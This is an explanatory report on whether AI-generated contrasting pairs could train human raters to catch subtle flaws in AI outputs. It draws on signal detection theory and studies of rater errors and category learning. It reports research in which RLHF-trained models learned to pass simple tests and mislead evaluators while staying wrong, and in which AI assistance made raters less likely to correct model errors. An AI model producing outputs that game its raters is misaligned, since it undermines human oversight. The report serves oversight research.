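# Training human raters to spot subtle AI errors with AI-generated contrasting examples

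## The proposal and how to measure whether it works

Companies that build AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater may be a contract worker comparing two chatbot answers, a programmer reading code that an AI agent wrote, or a doctor grading medical advice. Raters have little trouble with crude mistakes but struggle with subtle flaws, which are errors that make an output wrong or unsafe but that a competent reader often misses because the work around them is fluent and orderly.

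One proposed remedy is to train raters on contrasting pairs. A contrasting pair is two examples that are mostly alike but differ in the feature that decides their category, such as a sound output and a nearly identical flawed one. An AI system, the generator, would write, alter or select the pairs. After training, raters would go back to judging the outputs of an overseen model, which may be the generator itself, a related model or a very different one.

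### Where raters' judgements go

Raters are best known for their role in training. They score or compare a model's outputs, and developers use the results to train the model to produce more of what scored well. In the research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, describes a typical case in which the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters do. For instance, the model may write code for people who cannot tell by reading whether the code will run.

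In this setting, a rater who misses a flaw rewards it. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but if most raters overlook the same kind of flaw, the model learns that the flaw is acceptable. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a system trained on human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. As such systems improve, they may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways nobody notices.

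Raters also check finished models and monitor them in use. AISI expects automated filters to screen the actions of AI agents that developers do not fully trust, and a person to confirm any costly response. That person may be reading unfamiliar code among material that is almost all fine, and any harmful action they miss will go through.

Safety research may come to depend on such judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI agent is safe. People would have to decide, for example, how much an experiment reveals about whether the new agent is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). If they misjudge the experiment, every safety assessment that cites it may be worthless. The paper's central argument is that this could happen even if no AI sabotages anything. Researchers have devised methods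 for breaking a hard judgement into easier parts, but some of the parts still require judgement, and experts disagree about some of those.

AISI researchers Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) describe five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much material, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they can verify only what they have the expertise to check. Contrasting pairs are meant mainly to address the last of these. They might also help a little with attention, if practice helps people see flaws faster. They can't help with contested values, because a pair needs an agreed answer about which half is bad. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from an overlapping group, raises a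 more basic worry about what human feedback measures, because irrelevant alternatives and anchoring (the pull of a number seen earlier) distort people's comparisons.

Most of the remedies in AISI's agenda don't try to improve the raters themselves. They weight ratings by confidence, pool them, let raters talk first, or supply an AI assistant. Irving and Askell had already asked social scientists in 2019, among other questions, "Can we train people to be better judges?" They had in mind debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, and they suspected that it would work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They saw grounds for optimism in forecasting, where brief training in probability still improved people's predictions of world events one to two years later. They suggested training judges through peer review, argument mapping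 and tournaments, among other methods. Contrasting pairs are another candidate.

### A contrasting pair in full

Suppose someone asks an AI system for the average test score at each school, counting only pupils who attended at least 80% of their classes. The file has one row per pupil, giving school, attendance and score. Here is a sound analysis in the programming language Python, with the data library pandas already loaded as `pd`:

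```
data = pd.read_csv("pupils.csv")
data = data.dropna()
data = data[data.attendance >= 80]
data = data.groupby("school").mean()
result = data.score.sort_values()
print(result)
```

And here is a flawed one:

```
data = pd.read_csv("pupils.csv")
data = data.dropna()
data = data.groupby("school").mean()
data = data[data.attendance >= 80]
result = data.score.sort_values()
print(result)
```

Both versions contain the same six lines, but the third and fourth are swapped in the flawed one. Both run without an error and print a tidy list of schools and scores. The sound version filters out pupils with poor attendance and then averages the rest. In the flawed version the averaging comes first, so each row already represents a school when the filter runs, and it removes whole schools instead of individual pupils.

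Suppose a school has three pupils whose attendance is 100%, 100% and 70% and whose scores are 80, 76 and 42. The correct answer is 78, the average of the first two scores. The flawed program calculates an average attendance of 90%, keeps the school, and reports 66, the average of all three scores. It omits a second school, with attendance of 95%, 90% and 40%, because the average is 75%, although two of that school's pupils belong in the answer.

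Learners should get into the habit of asking, wherever a program filters data, what one row represents and whether the question was about that. The pair makes this issue easier to find because it leaves only two lines to suspect, whereas someone who sees only the flawed program with the label "wrong" has six.

Raters can also learn the wrong rule from a pair. From this one they could conclude that filters always go before averages, but if the client had asked about schools whose *average* attendance was at least 80%, the second program would have been correct. A good next pair might therefore keep the code and change the question. A single pair is not much of a curriculum, because a curriculum depends on the choice, order and difficulty of its examples.

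### Four links

The proposal works only if four things are true together.

For a pair to be valid, the sound half must really be sound, the flawed half must really be flawed, and nothing else may give the difference away. Irving and Askell set similar conditions for experiments on judges: the experimenters know the true answer, the false answer is plausible, and there are no "tells", by which they meant signs of lying that a human debater would show and an AI would not. A generator might leave different tells, such as a clumsier sentence wherever it has planted an error, and learners would then learn to spot the clumsiness instead of the error. The need for validity also limits where the method can be used. Anyone can check the school example by running both programs on six pupils, but no such test settles how much weight a disputed safety experiment deserves, so nobody can label the halves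 of that kind of pair with confidence. Contrasting pairs are therefore best suited to work that people can check given time and tools, but that raters have to judge without them.

People then have to learn from the pairs, which means getting better at judging new outputs, not just remembering the ones they studied.

Raters will train largely on manufactured flaws, which are errors that a person or system put into an output on purpose. The skill has to transfer to natural flaws, which a model makes without being told to, because those are what raters will face in their work. Irving and Askell raised a related doubt about whether good judgement in one domain carries over to another, and noted that expertise often doesn't.

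Finally, the skill has to last as the overseen model changes. The forecasting result is encouraging about how well people remember their training, but a new version of the model may stop making the errors that raters learned to catch and start making others. We should expect some of this drift when the raters' own verdicts train the model, because that training discourages only the flaws they catch.

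No known study tests all four links together on raters of AI outputs. The evidence comes from experiments that each address one or two links, often using pictures or school exercises instead of AI outputs. A good result for one link is not evidence for the others.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose that training on contrasting pairs raises the share of flawed outputs that raters catch from 60% to 80%. The raters may have learned to see the flaws, or a week of looking at errors may have made them more suspicious, so that they now call more outputs flawed, including sound ones.

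Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it for people who look for errors in AI outputs. These errors can include unfairness, but someone must first choose a standard of what is fair. The theory assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence of a flaw, felt perhaps as unease. Flawed outputs produce more evidence on average, but the ranges overlap because some good outputs look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The rater says "flawed" whenever the evidence passes a certain level.

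Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from flawed outputs and the average from sound ones, in standard deviations. It measures how well a judge tells the two apart, whatever the judge's readiness to say "flawed". The criterion is the level of evidence at which the judge says it. Both can be worked out from two observed rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the rater flags by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

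d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.253, z(0.8) is about 0.842, z(0.4) is about -0.253, and z(0.2) is about -0.842. A c of zero means the rater leans neither way. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to say "flawed", and a negative c means the rater is inclined to say it.

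Before training, our imaginary rater catches 60% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10. If hits rise to 80% while false alarms stay at 20%, d′ rises to about 1.68, and the rater has become better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. If hits rise to 80% and false alarms rise to 40%, d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, which is again about 1.10. The rater then tells flawed outputs from sound ones only as well as before, and the change shows up in c, which moves from 0.29 to −0.29.

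This difference matters when judging the value of a training course. More suspicion can be useful when a miss would be a disaster, but an instruction may be enough to produce it. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of "reasonable doubt" changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent. They also describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, and the remedies based on that finding would not help if their sensitivity had fallen.

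A test made up only of flawed outputs cannot distinguish the two kinds of improvement, because it records only hits. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the extreme case of a memory test that contains only faces the person has seen before. Someone with no memory can score 100% by saying "yes" every time. Adding sound outputs and reporting the percentage of correct answers is better, but that percentage can still differ between people with the same d′. In another of Wixted's examples, one person has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and a second has 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, but on an evenly split test the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%.

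### When most outputs are sound

In real work, few outputs may be flawed. The share that are flawed, called the base rate, strongly affects how likely a flagged output is to be flawed. Suppose the same rater, in each of the three states, reads 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are flawed.

| | Before training | More sensitive | Only more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
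| d′ | 1.10 | 1.68 | 1.10 |
| c | 0.29 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Flawed outputs caught, of 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms, of 950 sound outputs | 190 | 190 | 380 |
| All flags | 220 | 230 | 420 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13.6% | 17.4% | 9.5% |

Even the more sensitive rater is wrong about roughly five flags in six. Sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by nineteen to one, so a modest error rate on the sound ones swamps the catches. On a test where half the outputs were flawed, the same rater would be right about 80% of flags, and a training course that reported this figure would give a very rosy idea of the job. To catch 40 of the 50 and be right half the time, a rater could afford only 40 false alarms, a rate of about 4%. That takes a d′ of nearly 2.6. (The arithmetic also assumes that raters stay as alert with rare flaws as with common ones, which is doubtful.)

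Percent correct is an even worse measure here. The three states score 79%, 80% and 61%, while someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would score 95%.

Low precision can be acceptable if a second look is quick. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists were at one time told to go through all their images with a low bar for suspicion, then re-examine the positive ones with a high bar. For AI outputs, a second look might mean rerunning six lines of code, which takes a moment, or checking a disputed step in a long piece of research, which could take an expert days.

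### Testing with pairs, and testing without them

Raters could be tested in the same format in which they trained, by showing them both halves of a pair and asking which is flawed. This format has one real advantage: the rater's criterion doesn't affect the result, because the rater simply picks the more suspicious output. It also produces higher scores than asking raters to judge outputs one at a time. Under the standard assumptions, the expected share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A rater with a d′ of 1.10 should pick the flawed output 78% of the time, and one with a d′ of 1.68 should do so 88% of the time.

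Even that may understate the advantage when the pairs are closely matched. With the two school programs side by side, the swapped lines are easy to spot, even for someone who would have missed them in either program alone. Some raters compare two answers in their daily work, but those answers seldom match line for line, and an auditor usually has one output and no sound version to compare it with. A high score on pairs is therefore weak evidence that raters will find flaws in single outputs.

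d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from sound and from flawed outputs follows two bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width "particularly suspect". That assumption seems doubtful for AI outputs because some flaws are glaring and others almost invisible, which would widen the curve for flawed outputs. A yes-or-no test yields only one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, which is too few to check the assumption. If raters instead say how sure they are on a six-point scale from "surely sound" to "surely flawed", their answers yield five pairs, enough to estimate the relative width of the curves. The area under the line that joins those pairs on a graph also measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths.

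## What human raters miss, with and without AI help

To measure what raters miss, researchers need outputs with known faults. They can then count how many flawed outputs raters approve and check whether AI help lowers that number. Several groups have done this since 2023 with programs, legal questions, plans for robots and everyday factual claims.

### How a model's training can hide its flaws

Readers can miss flaws in an answer when its tone is confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid people recruited online to compare pairs of chatbot responses. Some gave overall scores and others checked the responses for a list of errors. Nobody could do both, so that one task would not influence the other. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite that work as evidence that people approve flawed responses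 that are assertive. They then asked what happens to a model trained on such approval.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on raters' judgements. Wen and colleagues applied it to a small model that wrote solutions to programming problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could write test cases and run the code. They misjudged 31.3% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF and 45.7% of those it wrote afterwards. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. The paper calls these approvals false positives, but in signal detection terms they are misses, because the rater failed to flag a flaw. Overall approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share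 of correct programs barely changed.

The reward in this case was a stand-in for human approval. In a pilot, the researchers had noticed that people wrote about two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. RLHF then produced programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. An incorrect program had typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after RLHF some incorrect programs passed all three to five. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students who might have read the code had to rely on testing it. They contained fewer of the errors that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Students spent slightly longer on each program, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540 before RLHF. The most likely explanation is that the flawed programs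 now gave less evidence of a flaw, which lowers a rater's sensitivity even if the criterion stays the same.

The same thing happened with questions about long passages of text, where the rewards did come from human judgements. Evaluators saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the right one of two answers. Their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% when the reward came from public votes on chatbot answers, and from 42.9% to 58.5% when it came from people's ratings of similar arguments. The models were small even for 2024, and ten students is a small sample, though nine of them did worse on the later programs.

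The students' habits were sensible, which makes designing a curriculum harder. A course that taught raters to run a couple of quick tests would have prepared them badly for these programs, and a model trained on the verdicts of better raters might adapt to those raters too. Training on manufactured flaws may also fail to prepare raters for real ones. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity and had caught deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's incorrect programs. People may generalise where such a detector does not, but this needs to be tested.

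### People and models make different mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets covering six kinds of oversight work. Raters judged, for example, whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether a statement about a culture was true. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as a committee's answer.

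Committees working without help were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. These results can be used to compare which items each got wrong, but not to judge how good people or models are at oversight in general, because the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

| Share of all items | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
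|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whose answer to take would be right on 78.0% of the items, more than ten points above either source alone. A second AI helped less than people did. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and models. Committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

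On robot tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that committees accepted. But committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. On reports about insider trading, Sonnet was quicker to accuse. It flagged 31 honest messages that committees cleared, but it also caught four deceptive ones that committees missed, while committees caught none that Sonnet missed. People seem to have had a low threshold for calling a robot's task unsafe and a high one for calling a message a lie. Part of the difference between people and the model may therefore be where they set their thresholds, which more practice at spotting flaws would not necessarily change.

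Combining two judges' answers does not always beat using the better judge alone, even when the two are known to err on different items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups in which software chose between the human's answer and the model's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the results averaged 0.3 points below using the better source for every item.

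### Why AI help made corrections rarer

The other way to combine people and models is to have the model help the rater. In one condition, raters saw a shortlist of up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a brief rationale. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters could not see which one Sonnet favoured. In another, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater, who could edit everything.

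Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the shortlist and 64.5% with the smaller questions. Underneath, two large changes almost cancelled out. (The figures for items the model got right follow from the paper's other numbers.)

| Form of help | Items | Committee accuracy without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist from Sonnet | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
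| Shortlist from Sonnet | Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |

With AI help, people's answers moved towards the model's. This improves their answers when the model is right, but an overseer is needed for the cases where it is wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. A committee that is right on 36.7% of those items can correct Sonnet on 12.7% of all items, while a committee that is right on only 20.6% of them can correct it on about 7%.

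On some items, Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but the right answer was also on the shortlist. Among raters who chose from the list on these items, only 11% picked the right answer on the deception dataset, and 16% on a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred. Hiding the ranking did not help much, perhaps because the rationales revealed it. The smaller questions often left raters little to do. On the questions about culture, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the boxes, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers.

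One item shows how AI help can sway raters. A user had asked whether any studies found bad effects of music on hormones, and raters had to choose between two replies that made the same four points. One ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while the other had a generic introduction and conclusion. All three unaided raters chose the reply that mentioned the movie, which the user had also preferred. Sonnet's rationale described the movie question as out of place, and Gemini's filled-in answers described it as irrelevant. All six raters who had AI help chose the other reply. The task left out the earlier conversation, so nobody could be sure which movie was meant, and the "right" answer is only one user's preference.

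Help may also have made raters more willing to judge a plan safe. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the shortlist and to 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

It is not certain that the help caused these changes. Shi and colleagues recruited raters separately for each condition, and their records do not show random assignment, so they call the comparisons observational. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people in the unaided group for the robot tasks. "Sonnet wrong" refers to Sonnet's answer when tested alone, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the tested models could search the web but the assistants could not. On one of these, a set of factual questions, committee accuracy was 26.3 points lower with the shortlist, which may be due as much to poor advice as to misplaced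 trust.

Scoring errors can also exaggerate the benefit of AI help. The researchers found that their software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided raters' answers to the culture questions because of how the answers were formatted, but almost none from raters who had Gemini's smaller questions. Fixing the error removed most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on that dataset.

### Checking an answer one has already seen

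In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well people without expertise can check an answer by looking things up. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a second estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a final estimate. A random half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check that answer.

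Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. The research questions did not help. Participants who had them finished with 73% correct, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had scored 75%. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists judged only 39% of its suggested lines of research likely to lead a non-expert to the truth.

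Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. Participants' comments partly support this. Several had searched for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and taken this as support. But some extra confidence is reasonable if a source is right three times in four and a fair search turns up nothing against it. These searches were poor tests because a non-lawyer can read the rule that refutes an answer without noticing that it does. Being more sceptical would not have been enough to help them notice. A course would have to teach people what a refutation looks like in that field, and contrasting pairs might do so if experts can supply the answers.

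An earlier experiment by the same team had a similar result. People who could chat freely with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, answered 69% of difficult questions correctly, while the model alone answered 75%. The team also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and people alone. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who didn't. This would fit a simple strategy in which people answer when they know and defer to the chatbot when they don't. That strategy can raise the combined score of person and chatbot, but it catches none of the chatbot's errors on questions the person cannot answer.

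The form of help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker got 87.7% of them right, and individual online raters got 75.1%. But the AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, and people did better on those. The researchers tested nine kinds of help on these 280 sentences, each with a separate group of raters, and a tenth group had no help. Some raters saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict, while others saw only parts of its output.

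Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Another group saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked from web pages, then reached their own verdicts. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, they scored 79.3%, against 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% against 61.5%, a difference too small to mean much, though seeing the evidence did not visibly reduce accuracy. Showing only the evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy across the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%, although its lead over most of the other forms could have been due to chance.

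In a later wave with the same pool of raters, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The unaided group scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences, to 70.0% from 74.1% without help. Jain and colleagues think practice had improved the raters' performance, which is plausible because many had done such tasks before. But this was not a test of training, because nobody had assigned some raters to practise and others not to, and the mix of people may have changed between waves.

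### When the error is in plain view

In most of these experiments, it is hard to tell whether people missed an error or saw signs of it and deferred. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ruled out the first possibility by marking which answers were correct. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise graded 5 out of 10, with each of its five answers labelled correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair grade 8 and the 5 harsh, while others saw only one, which made the fair grade 2 and the 5 lenient. Each teacher was randomly assigned to read that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI, and then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

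When the grade was too harsh, teachers who believed a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, and those who believed it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The effect for harsh grades seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with advanced degrees, and those confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap too much to be sure.

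Under the human label, teachers still ended up more than a point from the fair grade, and nearly two points away when the existing grade was lenient, even though the correct and incorrect answers were marked for them. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points or wanted to reward effort, and some probably stayed near the 5 because it was already there. Getting better at spotting errors would not have helped, since the errors were already marked. Contrasting pairs help raters who miss a flaw, but a rater who notices one and still lets the AI's verdict stand needs something else, such as clear responsibility for the decision.

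Experts do not always defer to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own observations, which is a mistake when both are based on the same image. A course that only taught raters to distrust AI would make them more likely to give its predictions too little weight.

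### Assistance during the judgement, training before it

Shortlists, research questions, selected quotations and comments from AI critics (models that point out possible flaws) are all forms of assistance: the rater receives them while judging an output, and they concern that output. In training, the AI helps prepare the rater beforehand, and the rater later judges new outputs without its advice.

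An AI assistant comments on an output whose quality nobody yet knows, so if it overlooks a flaw, the rater has no easy way to tell. Whoever makes a training pair can check both examples and discard bad pairs before a learner sees them, though some errors may still get through.

Training might also keep people's errors more independent of the model's. Shi and colleagues give a formula that shows why this matters:

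P(person right, model wrong) = P(person right) × P(model wrong) − C

The left side is the share of items on which the person could correct the model. C, which measures how much their errors overlap, is the share of items that both get wrong minus the share that both would get wrong if their errors were unrelated. For unaided committees and Sonnet, the product is 62.5% × 34.7% = 21.7% and C is 9.0 percentage points, which leaves the 12.7% in the first table. With Sonnet's shortlist, the product is almost the same, at 21.4%, but C rises to about 14.3 points, which leaves about 7%. If a course raised committee accuracy to 70% and C stayed at 9.0 points, people could correct Sonnet on about 15% of the items.

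One reason to hope that C would stay low is that a trained rater who works alone has no shortlist or filled-in answer to copy. If the model misjudges an output, the rater does not see that judgment, whereas they might if the model were also the assistant. The rater instead applies a general skill to each output, such as asking what one row of a table represents.

But training may leave every rater with the same gaps, because the generator can write lessons only about flaws that it or its supervisors know of. If the generator resembles the overseen model, those gaps could let the model's own errors through, and C would rise even though no rater had seen any advice. Training also cannot hide the model's answer when the output under review is itself an answer, as it was for the freelancers who checked GPT-4 on points of law. A trained rater would read the same fluent argument and face the same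 temptation to look for support for it.

All of this is untested. Jain and colleagues suggest future work on AI that teaches raters, and no known study has compared how much the errors of trained, assisted and unaided raters overlap with a model's. Researchers would need to report accuracy separately on the items the model gets wrong, because assistance has already raised overall accuracy while corrections became rarer.

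## Laboratory experiments on learning categories by contrast

Psychologists have long studied how people learn a category from examples alone, as a child learns the word "dog" or a doctor learns what a fracture looks like on an X-ray. Many experiments vary only the order of the examples, which matters because people tend to compare each example with the one just before or beside it. This research is relevant to whether people learn from contrasting pairs, though it mostly used paintings, photographs and invented shapes.

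Blocking means showing all the examples of one category before moving on to the next, and interleaving means mixing the categories. With three categories, a blocked order might run AAA BBB CCC and an interleaved order ABC ABC ABC.

### Twelve painters

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, set out to measure how much blocking, or showing one category's examples in a row, helps people learn the category. They found that blocking worked worse than mixing in examples from other categories. This contradicted the psychologist E. Z. Rothkopf's 1977 remark that "spacing is the friend of recall, but the enemy of induction", where induction means learning a category from its examples. The remark seems sensible, because six landscapes by one painter, seen in a row, ought to reveal what that painter's work has in common. Someone who sees five other painters in between may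 have forgotten the first landscape by the time the second appears.

In one experiment, 120 students saw 72 landscapes and skyscapes, six by each of 12 mostly little-known artists. Each painting stayed on the screen for three seconds with the artist's surname below it. Each student saw the paintings of six randomly chosen artists in blocks, one artist at a time, and the paintings of the other six interleaved. After a short counting task, the students saw new paintings by the same artists and picked a name for each. On the first 12 new paintings, they chose the correct name for 61% of those by interleaved artists and 35% of those by blocked artists. Guessing among 12 names would give about 8%. When 72 other students each studied under only one of the two schedules, the scores were 59% for interleaving and 36% for blocking.

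Kornell and Bjork ran another experiment, with a test that did not require names, to check whether interleaving had only helped students attach names to styles they would have recognised anyway. A further 80 students studied the paintings in the same way, then judged whether each test painting was by an artist they had studied. Half of the test paintings were by other artists with a similar style. Students recognised 77% of the new paintings by interleaved artists and 67% of those by blocked artists, while false alarms were about equally common for both, so interleaving had made students better at telling the studied artists from similar ones. This yes-or-no test is closer to a rater's job than the naming test, and it showed a smaller benefit, of about 0.4 standard deviations compared with 1.0.

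Most students did not notice the benefit of interleaving. In the first experiment, 78% of students scored higher on the interleaved artists, but after the test 78% said that blocking had been at least as good. When the researchers asked 28 students whether each artist's paintings had been blocked or interleaved, their answers about the blocked artists were little better than guesses. Kornell and Bjork think the students judged by how easy the learning had felt, and a run of similar paintings feels easy. Course designers should therefore test raters on new outputs rather than rely on asking them which lessons helped.

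### Contrast or the passage of time

Interleaving puts examples of different categories next to each other, and it also leaves more time between examples of the same category.

The extra time alone could explain the benefit. People remember things better when they study them on several occasions rather than all at once, a method psychologists call distributed practice. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 317 experiments on it, and Mawson and Kang found that it improved classroom learning by about half a standard deviation. A common explanation is that the learner has partly forgotten the first example by the time a second appears, and the effort of recalling it strengthens the memory. The learner also sees the category in more varied surroundings, which may make it easier to recall later.

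According to a rival explanation, discriminative contrast, learning depends on which paintings appear next to each other rather than on the extra time. When paintings by two artists appear one after the other, the viewer still remembers the first and can see how the second differs. Over many such comparisons, the viewer learns which features distinguish the artists. If this is right, a gap between two paintings that the viewer needs to compare should impair learning.

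Kang and Pashler (2012), in *Learning Painting Styles*, separated the two explanations by adding time between paintings by the same artist without showing any other artist's work in the gap. In their review of this research, *What you learn is more than what you see*, Carvalho and Goldstone (2015) report that students who saw blocks with gaps did no better than students who saw blocks without them, and that interleaving worked better than either.

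Birnbaum and colleagues, in experiments that Carvalho and Goldstone also describe, put an unrelated task between examples in both blocked and interleaved sequences. The interruption helped people who studied in blocks, though they still learned less than people who saw an uninterrupted interleaved sequence. But it hurt people who studied interleaved examples, lowering their learning to the level of people who had interrupted blocks. Distributed practice can explain why the interruption helped in blocks but not why it hurt in interleaved sequences, where it also increased the time between examples of the same category.

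*Similarity matters* (Brunmair and Richter, 2019) found a similar pattern when it pooled 17 results from studies that had varied the timing. Interleaving had an advantage of 0.73 standard deviations when examples followed each other immediately. With gaps of 10 or 30 seconds, the advantage was only 0.22, which could have been due to chance.

Contrasting pairs show two examples together, with no gap between them. It is less clear whether this works better than showing them in quick succession. Accounts of Kang and Pashler's work differ on whether showing two artists' paintings side by side improved on ordinary interleaving. Across studies that tried both formats, Brunmair and Richter found an interleaving advantage of 0.44 for simultaneous examples and 0.29 for successive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Carvalho and Goldstone describe an experiment with very similar faces in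 which simultaneous viewing helped more, but extra practice with successive faces narrowed the difference. For raters, seeing the two examples close together in time may matter more than seeing them on the same screen.

Distributed practice seems to matter more when the categories are easy to tell apart but hard to remember. *What Is the Mechanism Underlying the Interleaving Effect in Category Induction* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2021) discusses an experiment in which people learned to calculate the volumes of unusual solids. Interleaving helped them about equally whether problems on different solids came close together or far apart. Solids such as a wedge and a half cone are easy to tell apart, so the difficulty was in remembering which formula went with which solid. Raters also have to remember things, such as which checks to make, so they might benefit from spreading their training over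 several days even if each lesson depends on contrast.

### Whether people stop looking during a block

Blocking might also do worse because people get bored. After three paintings by the same artist, they may feel they know the style and look less carefully at the next three. Ge and colleagues tested this by tracking people's eyes as they studied the paintings Kornell and Bjork had used.

In the first experiment, 29 students saw each painting for three seconds. They later identified the artists of 43% of new paintings by interleaved artists and 16% of those by blocked artists. They had spent about the same time looking at the paintings and names under both schedules, and they didn't look less at paintings that came late in a block. Three seconds may be too short for attention to wander, so in a second experiment 25 students decided for themselves when to move on. They spent less time on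 later paintings in a block than on the first, but on average they still looked at blocked paintings and names for longer than interleaved ones, 7.1 seconds compared with 6.2. They scored 21% on the blocked artists and 55% on the interleaved ones.

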